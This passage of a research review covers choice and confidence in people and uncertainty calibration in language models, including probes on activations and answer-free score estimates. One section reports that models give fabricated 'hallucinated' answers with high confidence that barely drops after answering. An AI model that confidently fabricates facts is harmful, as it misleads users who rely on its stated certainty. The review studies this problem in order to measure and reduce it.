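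Blind-choice experiments, which Alós-Ferrer and Shi also discuss, give stronger evidence that choosing changes liking. People pick between options they can't tell apart and find out afterwards what they picked. The pick can't reveal a preference, but ratings of the chosen and rejected options still move apart. So choosing probably does change liking, though by less than the raw numbers from Brehm's method suggest. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), another response to the objection, takes this middle position in its title.

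### The same bettors, rated throughout

Brownstein adapted the racetrack study to a website and tested the same people before and after a bet. His first study had usable data from 90 people. They read detailed form charts for four horses and rated each horse's chance of winning on a 15-point scale. Then they learned that they would bet on a second race, with extra tickets in a $200 lottery if their horse won. The second race had the same four horses under new names and in a new order, so that people would not just repeat their earlier ratings. They rated the horses twice more, placed the bet, and rated them again.

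Ratings of the chosen horse rose after the bet (p < 0.02), as Knox and Inkster's result would suggest. But they had also risen before it, between the first race and the first rating for the second race (p < 0.01), and perhaps again by the next rating (p < 0.1). Ratings of the other horses stayed about the same before the bet.

Dissonance theory doesn't predict a rise in confidence before the bet. Brownstein explains it by people's tendency to make their judgements fit together: a horse's good record makes it seem more likely to win, which makes its other strengths seem more important and its rivals' strengths less so. *When deciding creates overconfidence* makes the related argument that people distort information while they are still deciding and end up with unjustified confidence in the option they choose.

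But Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. A bettor who notices something promising in a horse's chart will rate that horse higher and will also be more likely to back it. Ratings of the eventual choice would therefore rise on average even if everyone read the charts without bias. The rise after the bet could also have come from further reading, since people could look at the charts again while placing the bet and afterwards, and the study had no group that kept reading them without betting.

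People can also overrate an option they chose without being attached to it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* starts from the fact that people are more likely to choose an option if they have overestimated it. Suppose two horses each have a true 50% chance of beating the other, and a bettor's estimate for each is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, independently of the other. She backs the horse with the higher estimate. At least one estimate is 60% three times in four, so her estimate for the horse she backs averages 55%. The error exists before she bets and doesn't require a motive. In four studies, students and managers behaved as if they were unaware of this problem. Overconfidence in a chosen option is therefore poor evidence of attachment unless the experimenter can show that the choice increased the overconfidence.

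### Three effects that share a name

"Choice-supportive bias" can refer to a distortion in people's memory, in how they weigh later evidence, or in their confidence. Each can occur without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The memory effect is a change in what people recall about the options. In the standard experiment, which Mather and Johnson used, people choose between two options that each have a list of good and bad features. Later they see the features again and say which option each one belonged to. They tend to attribute good features to the option they chose and bad ones to the option they rejected. Henkel and Mather misled some people about which option they had chosen, and their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. The distortion can therefore arise when people try to remember, well after the choice. It matters more when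 someone rates an old decision from memory than when the question and answer are still in front of her.

Talluri and colleagues (2018) studied how people weigh evidence that arrives after they have made a choice. People watched a first burst of moving dots and judged which side of a reference line the motion fell on. They then watched a second burst and estimated the average direction across both bursts. The second burst influenced their estimates more when it agreed with their earlier choice than when it disagreed.

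A simple calculation shows how this could affect confidence. Suppose a person who has just answered a question comes across ten more clues, six of which point to the truth. If her answer is right, six clues support it and four oppose it, for a net score of +2. If it is wrong, the net score is −2. If she counts every supporting clue twice, the scores become +8 and +2, so she grows more confident even when she is wrong. But her score still depends only on how many of the ten clues support her answer, and it still rises with that number, so her calibration gets worse while her discrimination stays the same.

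The remaining possible effect is that people trust an answer more just because they chose it. This effect matters most for the timing of a confidence report.

### Choosing an answer or judging a circled one

Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990) expected that choosing an answer would increase overconfidence, but found that it reduced it. Chow (1999) describes the experiment in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*. Sniezek's team gave 104 undergraduates general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. One group chose an answer and rated the chance that it was right. A second group rated an answer that the researchers had circled arbitrarily. A third group gave pre-answer confidence ratings: they read each question and rated their chance of getting it right, without answering.

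All three groups were overconfident, but those who chose were the least overconfident and the best calibrated. Those who judged a circled answer were the most overconfident. The researchers suggested afterwards that choosing makes people think about both answers, while a circle leads them to focus on one and look for reasons in its favour. Juslin, Winman and Olsson cite the study for the idea that overconfidence comes from too little thought.

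The rating scale may have exaggerated the result for circled answers. Chow's account implies that this group also used a scale from 50% to 100%, which would have left people no way to report that they thought a circled answer was probably wrong. The comparison with the third group doesn't have this weakness, and it more closely matches asking for confidence before or after an answer.

An earlier experiment used a wider scale and got a similar result. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, asked students about general knowledge and upcoming basketball games. Chow reports that the study had 128 students, and that those who judged circled answers were told a coin toss had decided which one to circle. These students could give any probability from 0% to 100%. If a student gave a circled answer 30%, the researchers counted this as choosing the other answer with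 70% confidence. Overconfidence was 16.5 percentage points in this group, compared with 9.8 points among students who chose an answer and rated it on the same scale.

Part of that gap probably comes from the conversion. A student who has no idea might write 40% or 60% at random. If she is judging a circled answer, a rating of 40% is converted to 60%, but if she chose the answer herself, it stays at 40%. A third group chose an answer and rated it from 50% to 100%, so their ratings, like the converted ones, could not fall below 50%. Their overconfidence was between that of the other two groups, so this fairer comparison shows a smaller gap in the same direction.

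Chow also describes a conflicting result from a 1998 study by Scherer and De La Castro, in which people who chose their answers were more overconfident and less well calibrated than people who judged circled ones. Chow then ran a further experiment, predicting that choosing would raise overconfidence most when people cared about how well they did. Instead, when the instructions made the task matter more, people who judged circled answers were more overconfident than those who chose. When the instructions made it matter less, the two groups did not differ significantly.

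Three of these four studies contradict the idea that choosing an answer makes people overrate it. People could still become attached to the answers they choose, though. The circled answers used for comparison may bias people more than choosing does, and choosing may prompt useful thought that outweighs any attachment. The stakes also differ, since a bettor has put money on her horse, whereas a student who picks a quiz answer has little reason to defend it.

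### Writing down reasons against the answer

If people are overconfident because they look mainly for reasons they are right, looking for reasons they might be wrong should reduce their overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) with questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome.

In their first experiment, 68 volunteers chose answers to ten questions and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each was right. For ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. On these questions, their confidence was lower, they got more right, and their calibration was markedly better. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given a probability of 90% or more. But they also spent about three minutes on each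 of these questions, so the improvement might have come from the extra effort.

The second experiment tested whether the effort of writing reasons or their content improved calibration. Two hundred new volunteers answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then rated their confidence. Those who wrote a reason supporting their answer were no better calibrated than before, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Those who wrote a reason against it improved significantly. Those who wrote one of each improved slightly, but not significantly.

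People found it hard to produce contrary reasons. Of the 66 people asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers excluded these 11, though the improvement remained significant with them included. The overall gain was modest. On successive sets of ordinary questions, the calibration term of the Brier score was between 0.014 and 0.017, equivalent to a typical gap of 12 or 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On the later sets, with all three groups pooled, it was between 0.010 and 0.012, or a gap of 10 or 11 points. The pooled figure includes people who wrote supporting reasons, so the gain from contrary reasons alone was presumably larger.

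Koriat and colleagues also tested whether choosing an answer before writing reasons had affected the results. They had 44 more people write one reason for each answer before choosing. Calibration did not improve, so choosing first was probably not why the mixed reasons had failed to improve it. The test isn't conclusive, because people can silently settle on an answer before they write anything.

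In the first experiment, confidence correlated 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people largely ignore evidence against their choice. However, a judge who weighs both sides fairly could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the strength of the case for each answer is a whole number from 0 up, with each extra point half as likely as the one before. The judge picks the answer with the stronger case, and her confidence depends only on the margin between the two. Her confidence then correlates 0.91 with the strength of the case for the chosen answer and exactly 0 with the strength of the case for the rejected one. This is because a strong losing case requires an even stronger winning one, and with these odds the average margin is the same whether the losing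 case is strong or weak. The second experiment is better evidence that people ignore opposing reasons, because the researchers controlled which reasons people wrote.

Even that experiment doesn't show how contrary reasons help. Someone who is 80% confident and right 70% of the time would become better calibrated if she took ten percentage points off every rating, without learning anything about which of her answers are wrong. Asking people for an objection may work partly as a general warning to be less confident.

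Later tests of related remedies have had mixed results. Chow cites a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which overconfidence fell when people had to justify their answers to a group. In *Known Unknowns* (2015), people became less overconfident after listing what they did not know about a question. But Hu and Simmons (2023) found that asking people how likely every possible outcome was usually failed to reduce overconfidence. They ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and measured confidence with rating scales, stated probabilities and bets for money. They had expected the remedy to work because earlier research suggested it would, but that research had methodological confounds, which they removed. Their result fits the weak effect of writing one reason on each side. A person can consider every possibility, including her own answer,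 without looking for a reason why that answer might be wrong.

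## Language models rating themselves before and after answering questions

A person who rates the same question twice may just repeat the first rating. But a language model carries nothing over between separate conversations, so a researcher can collect both ratings for every question. Kale did this in two studies, in July and October 2026.

The logic-puzzle result described earlier, in which Claude's confidence became less accurate after it answered, comes from the October study. For every kind of question, the model rated its confidence from the question alone, then solved the problem, then rated its confidence in that solution, each in a separate prompt. The prompt for the solution didn't mention confidence. The last prompt labelled the answer as the model's own and included an instruction not to solve the problem again.

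OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, 500 questions posted on the site Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles. The margins below are 95% intervals.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 ± 0.027 | 0.194 ± 0.021 | 0.209 ± 0.028 | 0.203 ± 0.025 | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 |
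| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 ± 0.041 | 0.315 ± 0.045 | 0.366 ± 0.037 | 0.330 ± 0.037 | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 ± 0.039 | 0.286 ± 0.041 | 0.469 ± 0.035 | 0.313 ± 0.036 | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.071 ± 0.023 | 0.077 ± 0.024 | 0.119 ± 0.019 | 0.114 ± 0.020 | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 |
| Claude, maths | 0.188 ± 0.061 | 0.108 ± 0.064 | 0.231 ± 0.051 | 0.140 ± 0.047 | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 |
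| Claude, logic | 0.341 ± 0.051 | 0.472 ± 0.053 | 0.316 ± 0.029 | 0.456 ± 0.041 | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 |

As a rough check, each change can be compared with its two margins combined (the square root of the sum of their squares). Seven of the 18 changes are larger than that, none of them on trivia. On maths, Claude's AUROC and Brier score clearly improved, but its ECE improved by slightly less than the combined margin. GPT-5.4's ECE on maths changed by slightly more than the combined margin. On logic, GPT-5.4's ECE and Brier score improved a lot, and Claude's got a lot worse. Claude's AUROC on logic fell by 0.072, slightly less than the combined margin of 0.075. The check is probably too strict, because both ratings concern the same questions and a paired comparison could detect smaller changes.

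The two big improvements were of different kinds. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is about the same at every confidence level, the calibration term of the Brier score is roughly the square of ECE. For GPT-5.4 on logic, that term fell from 0.233 to 0.082, which accounts for almost all of the improvement in its Brier score. Its AUROC hardly moved, so GPT-5.4 seems to have brought its overall confidence closer to its accuracy without getting better at telling which solutions were wrong. Its late Brier score of 0.313 is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50% confidence. For Claude on maths, the same calculation accounts for only 0.024 of a 0.091 improvement. The rest came from telling right answers from wrong ones, which Claude could not do at all before answering.

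Kale capped every output at 450 tokens, a few hundred words, which could exaggerate the benefit of answering first. Hard problems can need more. If the cap cut off some solutions, the models failed questions they might otherwise have solved, and they could not have foreseen this in their early ratings. After answering, they could easily recognize that a solution that stops halfway is bad. Kale explains Claude's results on logic by suggesting that extended reasoning can create false certainty, but the cap kept the solutions short, which makes this explanation less convincing.

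### Two versions of the logic result

Kale's July study also covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of its 24 ECE and AUROC figures for them match the October ones to within rounding. The two exceptions are both on logic. GPT-5.4's early ECE is 0.38 in July and 0.483 in October. Claude's early ECE is 0.34 in both, but its late ECE is 0.27 in July and 0.472 in October, so answering improved its calibration in the July results and worsened it in the October ones.

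The October figure is more plausible. The refinement term of a Brier score can't exceed 0.25, so Claude's late score of 0.456 requires a calibration term of at least 0.206. That implies confidence and accuracy typically differ by about 45 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an ECE of 0.27. Claude's AUROC on logic fell from about 0.77 to 0.70 in both versions. Kale describes a wider mix of logic questions for the July study, so the difference could be real, but then it is strange that everything else matches. Claude's decline is probably real, though an independent replication would help.

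### Translated questions and local ones

Kale machine-translated all three sets of questions into Marathi, had native speakers check samples, and repeated the October experiment. Most ECE values changed by 0.03 or less. The largest change was on trivia, where Claude's early ECE rose from 0.071 in English to 0.122 in Marathi. On logic, the two models still moved in opposite directions after answering. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from about 0.51 to 0.31, and Claude's rose from about 0.33 to 0.51. Because the puzzles were the same, this rules out a quirk of the English wording but doesn't show that the result would hold for other puzzles.

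Three native speakers also used Marathi news reports to write 201 new questions about local events, such as which part of the city of Nashik was covered by a 2022 court order against felling trees. Both models were badly calibrated on these questions before answering, and both improved afterward. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.287 and Claude's from 0.378 to 0.255.

So answering can improve calibration on factual questions, even though it did almost nothing on English trivia. Perhaps a question about Nashik looks answerable until the model has to produce a name. The AUROC gains were only about 0.06 for each model, which could easily be chance with 201 questions. Kale also warns that being local isn't the only difference between the local questions and the translated ones.

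### Confidence in fabricated answers

Confidence differed by type of mistake, which the average scores don't show. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from the October study into gaps in knowledge, failures of reasoning, and "hallucinated" knowledge, meaning invented facts or misused theorems. Average confidence in the hallucinated answers was 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after, the highest of the three groups both times. Confidence was lowest for failures of reasoning.

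The definitions produce some of this difference. Annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if the model made things up "confidently" and as a knowledge gap if it hedged, so they were partly sorting by how sure the model sounded. The model's confidence fell by only eight points after it gave a fabricated answer, so someone relying on ratings given after the answer would miss many fabrications.

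Finlay and colleagues suggest using the change from early to late confidence as a diagnostic for each question. In Kale's sample, the size of that change did not distinguish the three kinds of error (p = 0.366).

### Reading confidence from a model's activations

The July study adds five open models, whose internal activations researchers can inspect: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and three sizes of Qwen3. Its questions come from nine datasets, three each for facts, logic and maths, with 1,800 questions from each. The early prompt also differs slightly, inviting the model to think briefly about how many steps the problem needs and what could go wrong.

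The open models' stated ratings were better when given after answering. AUROC rose in all 15 comparisons (five models on three subjects), by 0.02 to 0.08, and ECE fell in 14 and stayed level in the other. Most of the individual changes are no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for an improvement is their consistent direction. For single questions, ratings given after answering are usually better, although some experiments with whole batches of questions have found the opposite.

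Kale then tried to predict correctness directly from the activations. For each rating prompt, Kale recorded the activations at the last token, just before the model began to reply, and trained a logistic regression on them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, compressed to 128 numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. An early probe used activations from the prompt that showed only the question, and a late probe used those from the prompt that also showed the answer. The table gives each predictor's average AUROC across the five models, including a fifth predictor described in the next part.

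| Subject | Stated before | Stated after | Early probe | Distilled predictor | Late probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Maths | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The late probe beat the early one in every subject, so answering adds information to the model's internal state as well as to its stated confidence. But the early probe, which used only the question, also beat the confidence that models stated after answering. The method of measuring confidence mattered at least as much here as the timing.

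That comparison favors the probes, because Kale trained them on hundreds of questions marked right or wrong, while the models had to give a number with no feedback. A probe may also learn which kinds of question the models tend to get wrong, something anyone could learn from the same records.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested that possibility on six open models. They averaged a model's activations separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, then built a probe that scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. For comparison, they trained predictors on a numerical summary of the question's text that didn't come from the model being tested. The text-based predictors did slightly better on trivia. On new subjects, such as which country a city is in or when a notable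 person was born, the probe did clearly better than the text-based predictors and also beat the confidence that models stated in advance. So the activations seem to contain something about the model's own knowledge. The probe trained on trivia even worked on simple sums like 5 plus 2, but its predictions were near chance on school word problems that take several steps, however much trivia the researchers trained it on.

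### Training an early predictor to imitate a late one

Kale estimates that asking a model for its confidence after it answers takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as asking before, because the model must write the answer first. If the user wants the answer anyway, the only extra computation is one short request. But a system that has to decide whether to look something up, or pass a question to a stronger model, needs an estimate before it generates an answer.

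Kale's solution is to *distil* the late probe, meaning to train a cheaper predictor to copy it. The late probe first gives each training question a confidence tᵢ between 0 and 1. The new predictor then learns to reproduce tᵢ from hᵢ, the activations the model had before it answered, by minimizing

loss = Σ (tᵢ − v·hᵢ − c)² + λ‖v‖²

where v is a list of weights and c is a constant. The second term, with its strength set by λ, keeps the weights small so that the predictor doesn't fit accidents in the training data. This is ordinary ridge regression. Once trained, the predictor needs only the question.

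Copying the late probe works better than learning from the record of right and wrong answers because the probe can give the early predictor a less noisy target, though the predictor still can't learn anything that only the answer would reveal. For example, suppose the model gets 70% of a group of questions right, and the questions look alike before it answers. The outcomes are all ones and zeros, with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.21. If an ideal late probe outputs 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.5 for the other half, its outputs also average 0.7, but their variance is only 0.04. A predictor trained on either target should settle on 0.7, but it will need fewer examples if it trains on the probe's outputs.

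The distilled predictor had a higher AUROC than the early probe in all three subjects. Going by the averages in the table, it closed 58% of the gap to the late probe on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, possibly because those figures average the share closed in each separate case. In a test with 600 training questions per subject, calibration improved too:

| Subject | ECE, early probe | ECE, distilled | ECE, late probe |
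|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Maths | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

The benefit depends on the type of predictor. When Kale used logistic regression instead of ridge regression for the distilled predictor, its expected calibration error was higher than the early probe's on facts and maths and about equal on logic.

Kale also reports that the distilled predictor beats an early probe when both are trained on 25 examples. The comparison is unfair because the late probe that supplied the 25 targets had learned from the full training set. The method saves labelled data only for someone who already has a good late probe.

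The distilled predictor also beat the early probe on other datasets in the same subject, but by a smaller margin. After training on 500 questions, it had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 on a new dataset, compared with 0.31 for the early probe. Neither predictor transferred between subjects. When Kale trained them on one subject and tested them on another, both had an ECE of roughly 0.55 to 0.63, which is worse than always predicting 50%, since that gives an ECE of at most 0.5.

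In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample many answers to a prompt, measure how much their meanings vary, and train a small model to predict that variation before the main model answers.

### Whether the answer or the reasoning helps

In both of Kale's studies, the late rating could draw on the working as well as the answer, so the gain could come from either. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied only how much the model reasoned before answering. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which normally reasons at length before it answers. The model always gave its confidence straight after its answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off when it reached a set number of tokens or, if the model stopped early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

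They used 270 questions, about half of them factual and half mathematical. The table compares no reasoning with about 200 tokens of it.

| Questions | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, 200 tokens | AUROC, no reasoning | AUROC, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.00 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.01 |

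The factual questions are the best evidence that an answer on its own was not enough to produce a good rating. On these questions, reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right but greatly improved how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma are too harsh in describing confidence without reasoning as barely better than random. They base this on the 0.56 for all questions together, which is lower than the figure for either group. That can happen when a model is as confident about maths, where it is usually wrong, as it is about facts.

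Podolak and Verma think that confidence ratings improve because reasoning brings up alternative answers, and that the model's final number summarizes how much those answers disagree. They tested this by giving the reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers considered and then predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the spread of its prediction to measure uncertainty. When GPT-4o-mini had about 3,400 tokens of reasoning to read, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings.

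The written reasoning therefore probably contains much of the relevant information, but the reader could have done so well for other reasons. GPT-4o-mini was prompted for the correct answer as well as the candidates, so it could add one from its own knowledge, and an extra plausible option makes a wrong answer look less certain. DeepSeek was told to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the reader could sometimes find remarks about confidence in the text. The two measures also had a rank correlation of 0.57, which is modest if both are supposed to summarize the same alternatives.

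The researchers also conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report, but the probes used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count against this. This same version of DeepSeek was one of the six models they tested, and before it wrote anything, its activations carried information about whether it would be right. A better reading is that the model makes little use of that information when it has to state a number straight away.

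How a model reasons also affects its confidence ratings. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports an experiment in which researchers edited the same DeepSeek model's reasoning, then asked it again for an answer and a confidence rating. In one version, they kept only the steps that supported the final answer and cut the alternatives and changes of mind. On trivia, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150). AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734 but stayed above the 0.689 for no reasoning. So one-sided reasoning still helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, but left it about as overconfident as if it had not reasoned. Koriat and colleagues found something similar in people, whose calibration improved when they wrote a reason against their answer but not when they wrote one in favour.

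Removing only the passage in which the model reflected on its confidence lowered AUROC less, to 0.763. The model's reasoning about the question seems to matter more than its reflection on its confidence.

Ordinary chat models, which don't tend to backtrack this way, may benefit less from reasoning. The same researchers cut off each model's reasoning at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating each time. On a set of factual questions, the ordinary models had their best Brier scores with no reasoning, while the reasoning models' scores improved as they reasoned further. So when ordinary models rate their confidence on factual questions more accurately after answering, the improvement may come mostly from seeing the answer.

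*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations just before its answer began had no effect on the confidence it later stated, while changing some activations after the answer did. The researchers take this to mean that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer.

If it only becomes clear whether a model can solve a problem as it reasons, then more reasoning should make success harder to predict from the question alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found some sign of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. The model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 87% at the lowest setting to 92% at the highest, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the question alone fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But a more flexible probe still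 reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so part of the signal remained and was just harder for a linear probe to read.

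## Estimating a score without answering the questions

Language models usually rate their confidence on a single question more accurately after answering it. But in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that with batches of ten questions, models estimated their scores more accurately from reading the questions alone than after answering them. The three main models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, date from the first half of 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

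### Ten questions, one number

The questions were multiple-choice and covered nine subjects: physics, chemistry and biology, each at high-school, college and expert level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who hold or are studying for a PhD.

In the answer-free condition, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly. It then answered the same questions in a separate prompt, using only letters, to give the actual score. An estimate of 7 counts as 70% confidence.

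Xu and colleagues compared this with five other methods:

- ordinary prompting: the model answers one question and states its confidence in that answer
- several guesses: it lists its best guesses, with a probability for each
- sampling: it answers three times, and the researchers combine the answers and the stated confidence
- token probability: the researchers use the probability of the first token of the answer
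- quiz: the model answers ten questions and estimates how many it got right

The quiz is the fair control for the answer-free method because it also uses a batch of ten questions, but asks for the estimate after the answers. Ordinary prompting differs in both timing and format, since it asks about one answer instead of ten. Format alone can matter. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites research in which people were more overconfident when they gave probabilities than when they estimated how many answers were right.

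The table gives the mean ECE over the nine subjects, recalculated from the paper's results for each subject. The figures are in percentage points, so 24.7 means an ECE of 0.247.

| Method | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Several guesses | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Sampling | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Token probability | 16.7 | – | – |
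| Quiz | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Answer-free | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

The answer-free method has the lowest average ECE for every model, and it beat the quiz in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and subject. But the paper's averages for GPT-4o and Claude appear to be swapped. Its main result, a 58.4% reduction in GPT-4o's ECE compared with ordinary prompting, is really Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%, or 26% compared with the quiz. Xu and colleagues' version in the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics has the same averages and claim.

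For GPT-4o, moving from ordinary single-question prompting to a quiz lowered ECE by 5.3 points, and leaving out the answers lowered it by another 4.6. For Claude, the quiz with answers did worse than ordinary prompting, so the whole improvement came from leaving out the answers.

For Llama and Claude, asking for several guesses did nearly as well as the answer-free method, so most of the improvement was possible even when the model had to answer. Perhaps listing alternatives makes a model less confident in its top guess.

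Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with the questions in random order and in groups of five. The answer-free method still had a lower mean ECE than the quiz, at 13.0 against 17.6 in random order and 17.2 against 23.5 in groups of five. On 100 open-ended questions from the SimpleQA dataset, GPT-4o's average confidence was 78% in the quiz and 25% answer-free, while its accuracy was 36% both times. The paper reports an answer-free ECE of 6 for these questions, which must be wrong because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. That gap was 11 points answer-free, still far below the 42 points in the quiz.

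### Why lower estimates help on hard questions

The answer-free method did worst on MMLU biology, where all three models got most questions right. On college biology, Llama's ECE was 1.4 with ordinary prompting, 5.0 in the quiz and 17.1 with the answer-free method. The next table compares the quiz with the answer-free method on the expert questions and the two MMLU biology subjects.

| Model | Expert, quiz | Expert, answer-free | MMLU biology, quiz | MMLU biology, answer-free |
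|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6 | 16.8 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50.2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

A general drop in confidence would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on everything and gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. Its confidence is off by 5 points on the easy questions and 55 on the hard ones. If it reports 75% instead, the errors become 15 and 35 points, and the average error falls from 30 points to 25, although the model is no better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Only two of the nine subjects in Xu and colleagues' test are really easy, so low estimates reduce the average error.

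A constant estimate would have done almost as well. If Llama had said "6 out of 10" every time, its mean ECE would have been 14.9, compared with the 14.5 it achieved. The best constants for Claude and GPT-4o are 5 and 7, and each gives a mean ECE of 16.0, which is better than the quiz. Nobody could choose these constants without knowing the scores, but they show that a low mean ECE requires little skill.

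Still, the models lowered some estimates more than others. GPT-4o's average confidence on the expert questions was 73% in the quiz and 61% answer-free, while on the other six subjects it barely changed (91% and 90%). Llama's answer-free estimates also seem to have varied a good deal, although Xu and colleagues describe its confidence as fairly flat across difficulty. Their reported accuracy and ECE imply that its average estimate was at least 78% on high-school biology and at most 51% on expert physics. In the quiz, Llama's accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 80.0 in four of the nine subjects, as they would if it had said "8 out of 10" every time.

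People also overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, and before seeing the correct answers, the students estimated their scores.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people flatter themselves. A student starts with an expectation of her score, and taking the quiz gives her an imperfect sense of how she did. A sensible estimate combines the two:

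estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × sense of how it went

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and should be larger when a student's sense of how the quiz went is less reliable. Before seeing the questions, students expected to score 5.36 on average. This expectation raises the estimate on a hard quiz and lowers it on an easy one.

A model that hasn't answered the questions has less information, so its estimates should stay closer to its starting expectation. That fits the low estimates on biology made without answering. It doesn't explain why Llama seems to have kept estimating "8 out of 10" in the quiz, where its answers should have given it more information.

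Xu and colleagues plot the estimates GPT-4o made without answering the questions against Moore and Healy's human data, and find them closer to the human pattern than estimates from the other methods. But Moore and Healy's students had already answered the questions when they estimated their scores, so the matching condition for GPT-4o is the one in which it took the quiz. From the hard quizzes to the easy ones, the students' estimates rose by about 0.88 points for every point of actual score. Across the nine subjects, GPT-4o's estimates rose by about 0.51 points per point of actual score when it took the quiz, and by about 0.78 when it estimated without answering.

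### What a total leaves out

An estimate of 7 out of 10 doesn't show which three answers are probably wrong. Errors can also cancel out, so a model that assigns full confidence to three wrong answers and none to three right ones can still estimate the total exactly.

A batch estimate can therefore help someone decide whether to trust a model with expert chemistry, but not which of its answers to check. Xu and colleagues report only ECE, so their results don't show whether leaving out the answer helps or harms discrimination.

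*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a study of newer models, tests a method that bases confidence on past experience, either before or after the model attempts the question. In one comparison of four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version that runs before the attempt had better ECE on every model but worse AUROC. For Claude, ECE was 0.025 before the attempt and 0.059 after it, while AUROC was 0.892 before and 0.963 after.

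### Scores estimated before and after a game

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after three games. The players guessed what 20 sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed university. They made the first estimate after a short practice round with feedback, but before seeing the main questions. It therefore isn't strictly pre-answer confidence, and it was based on less information than the answer-free estimates in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

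| Game | Player | Average score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
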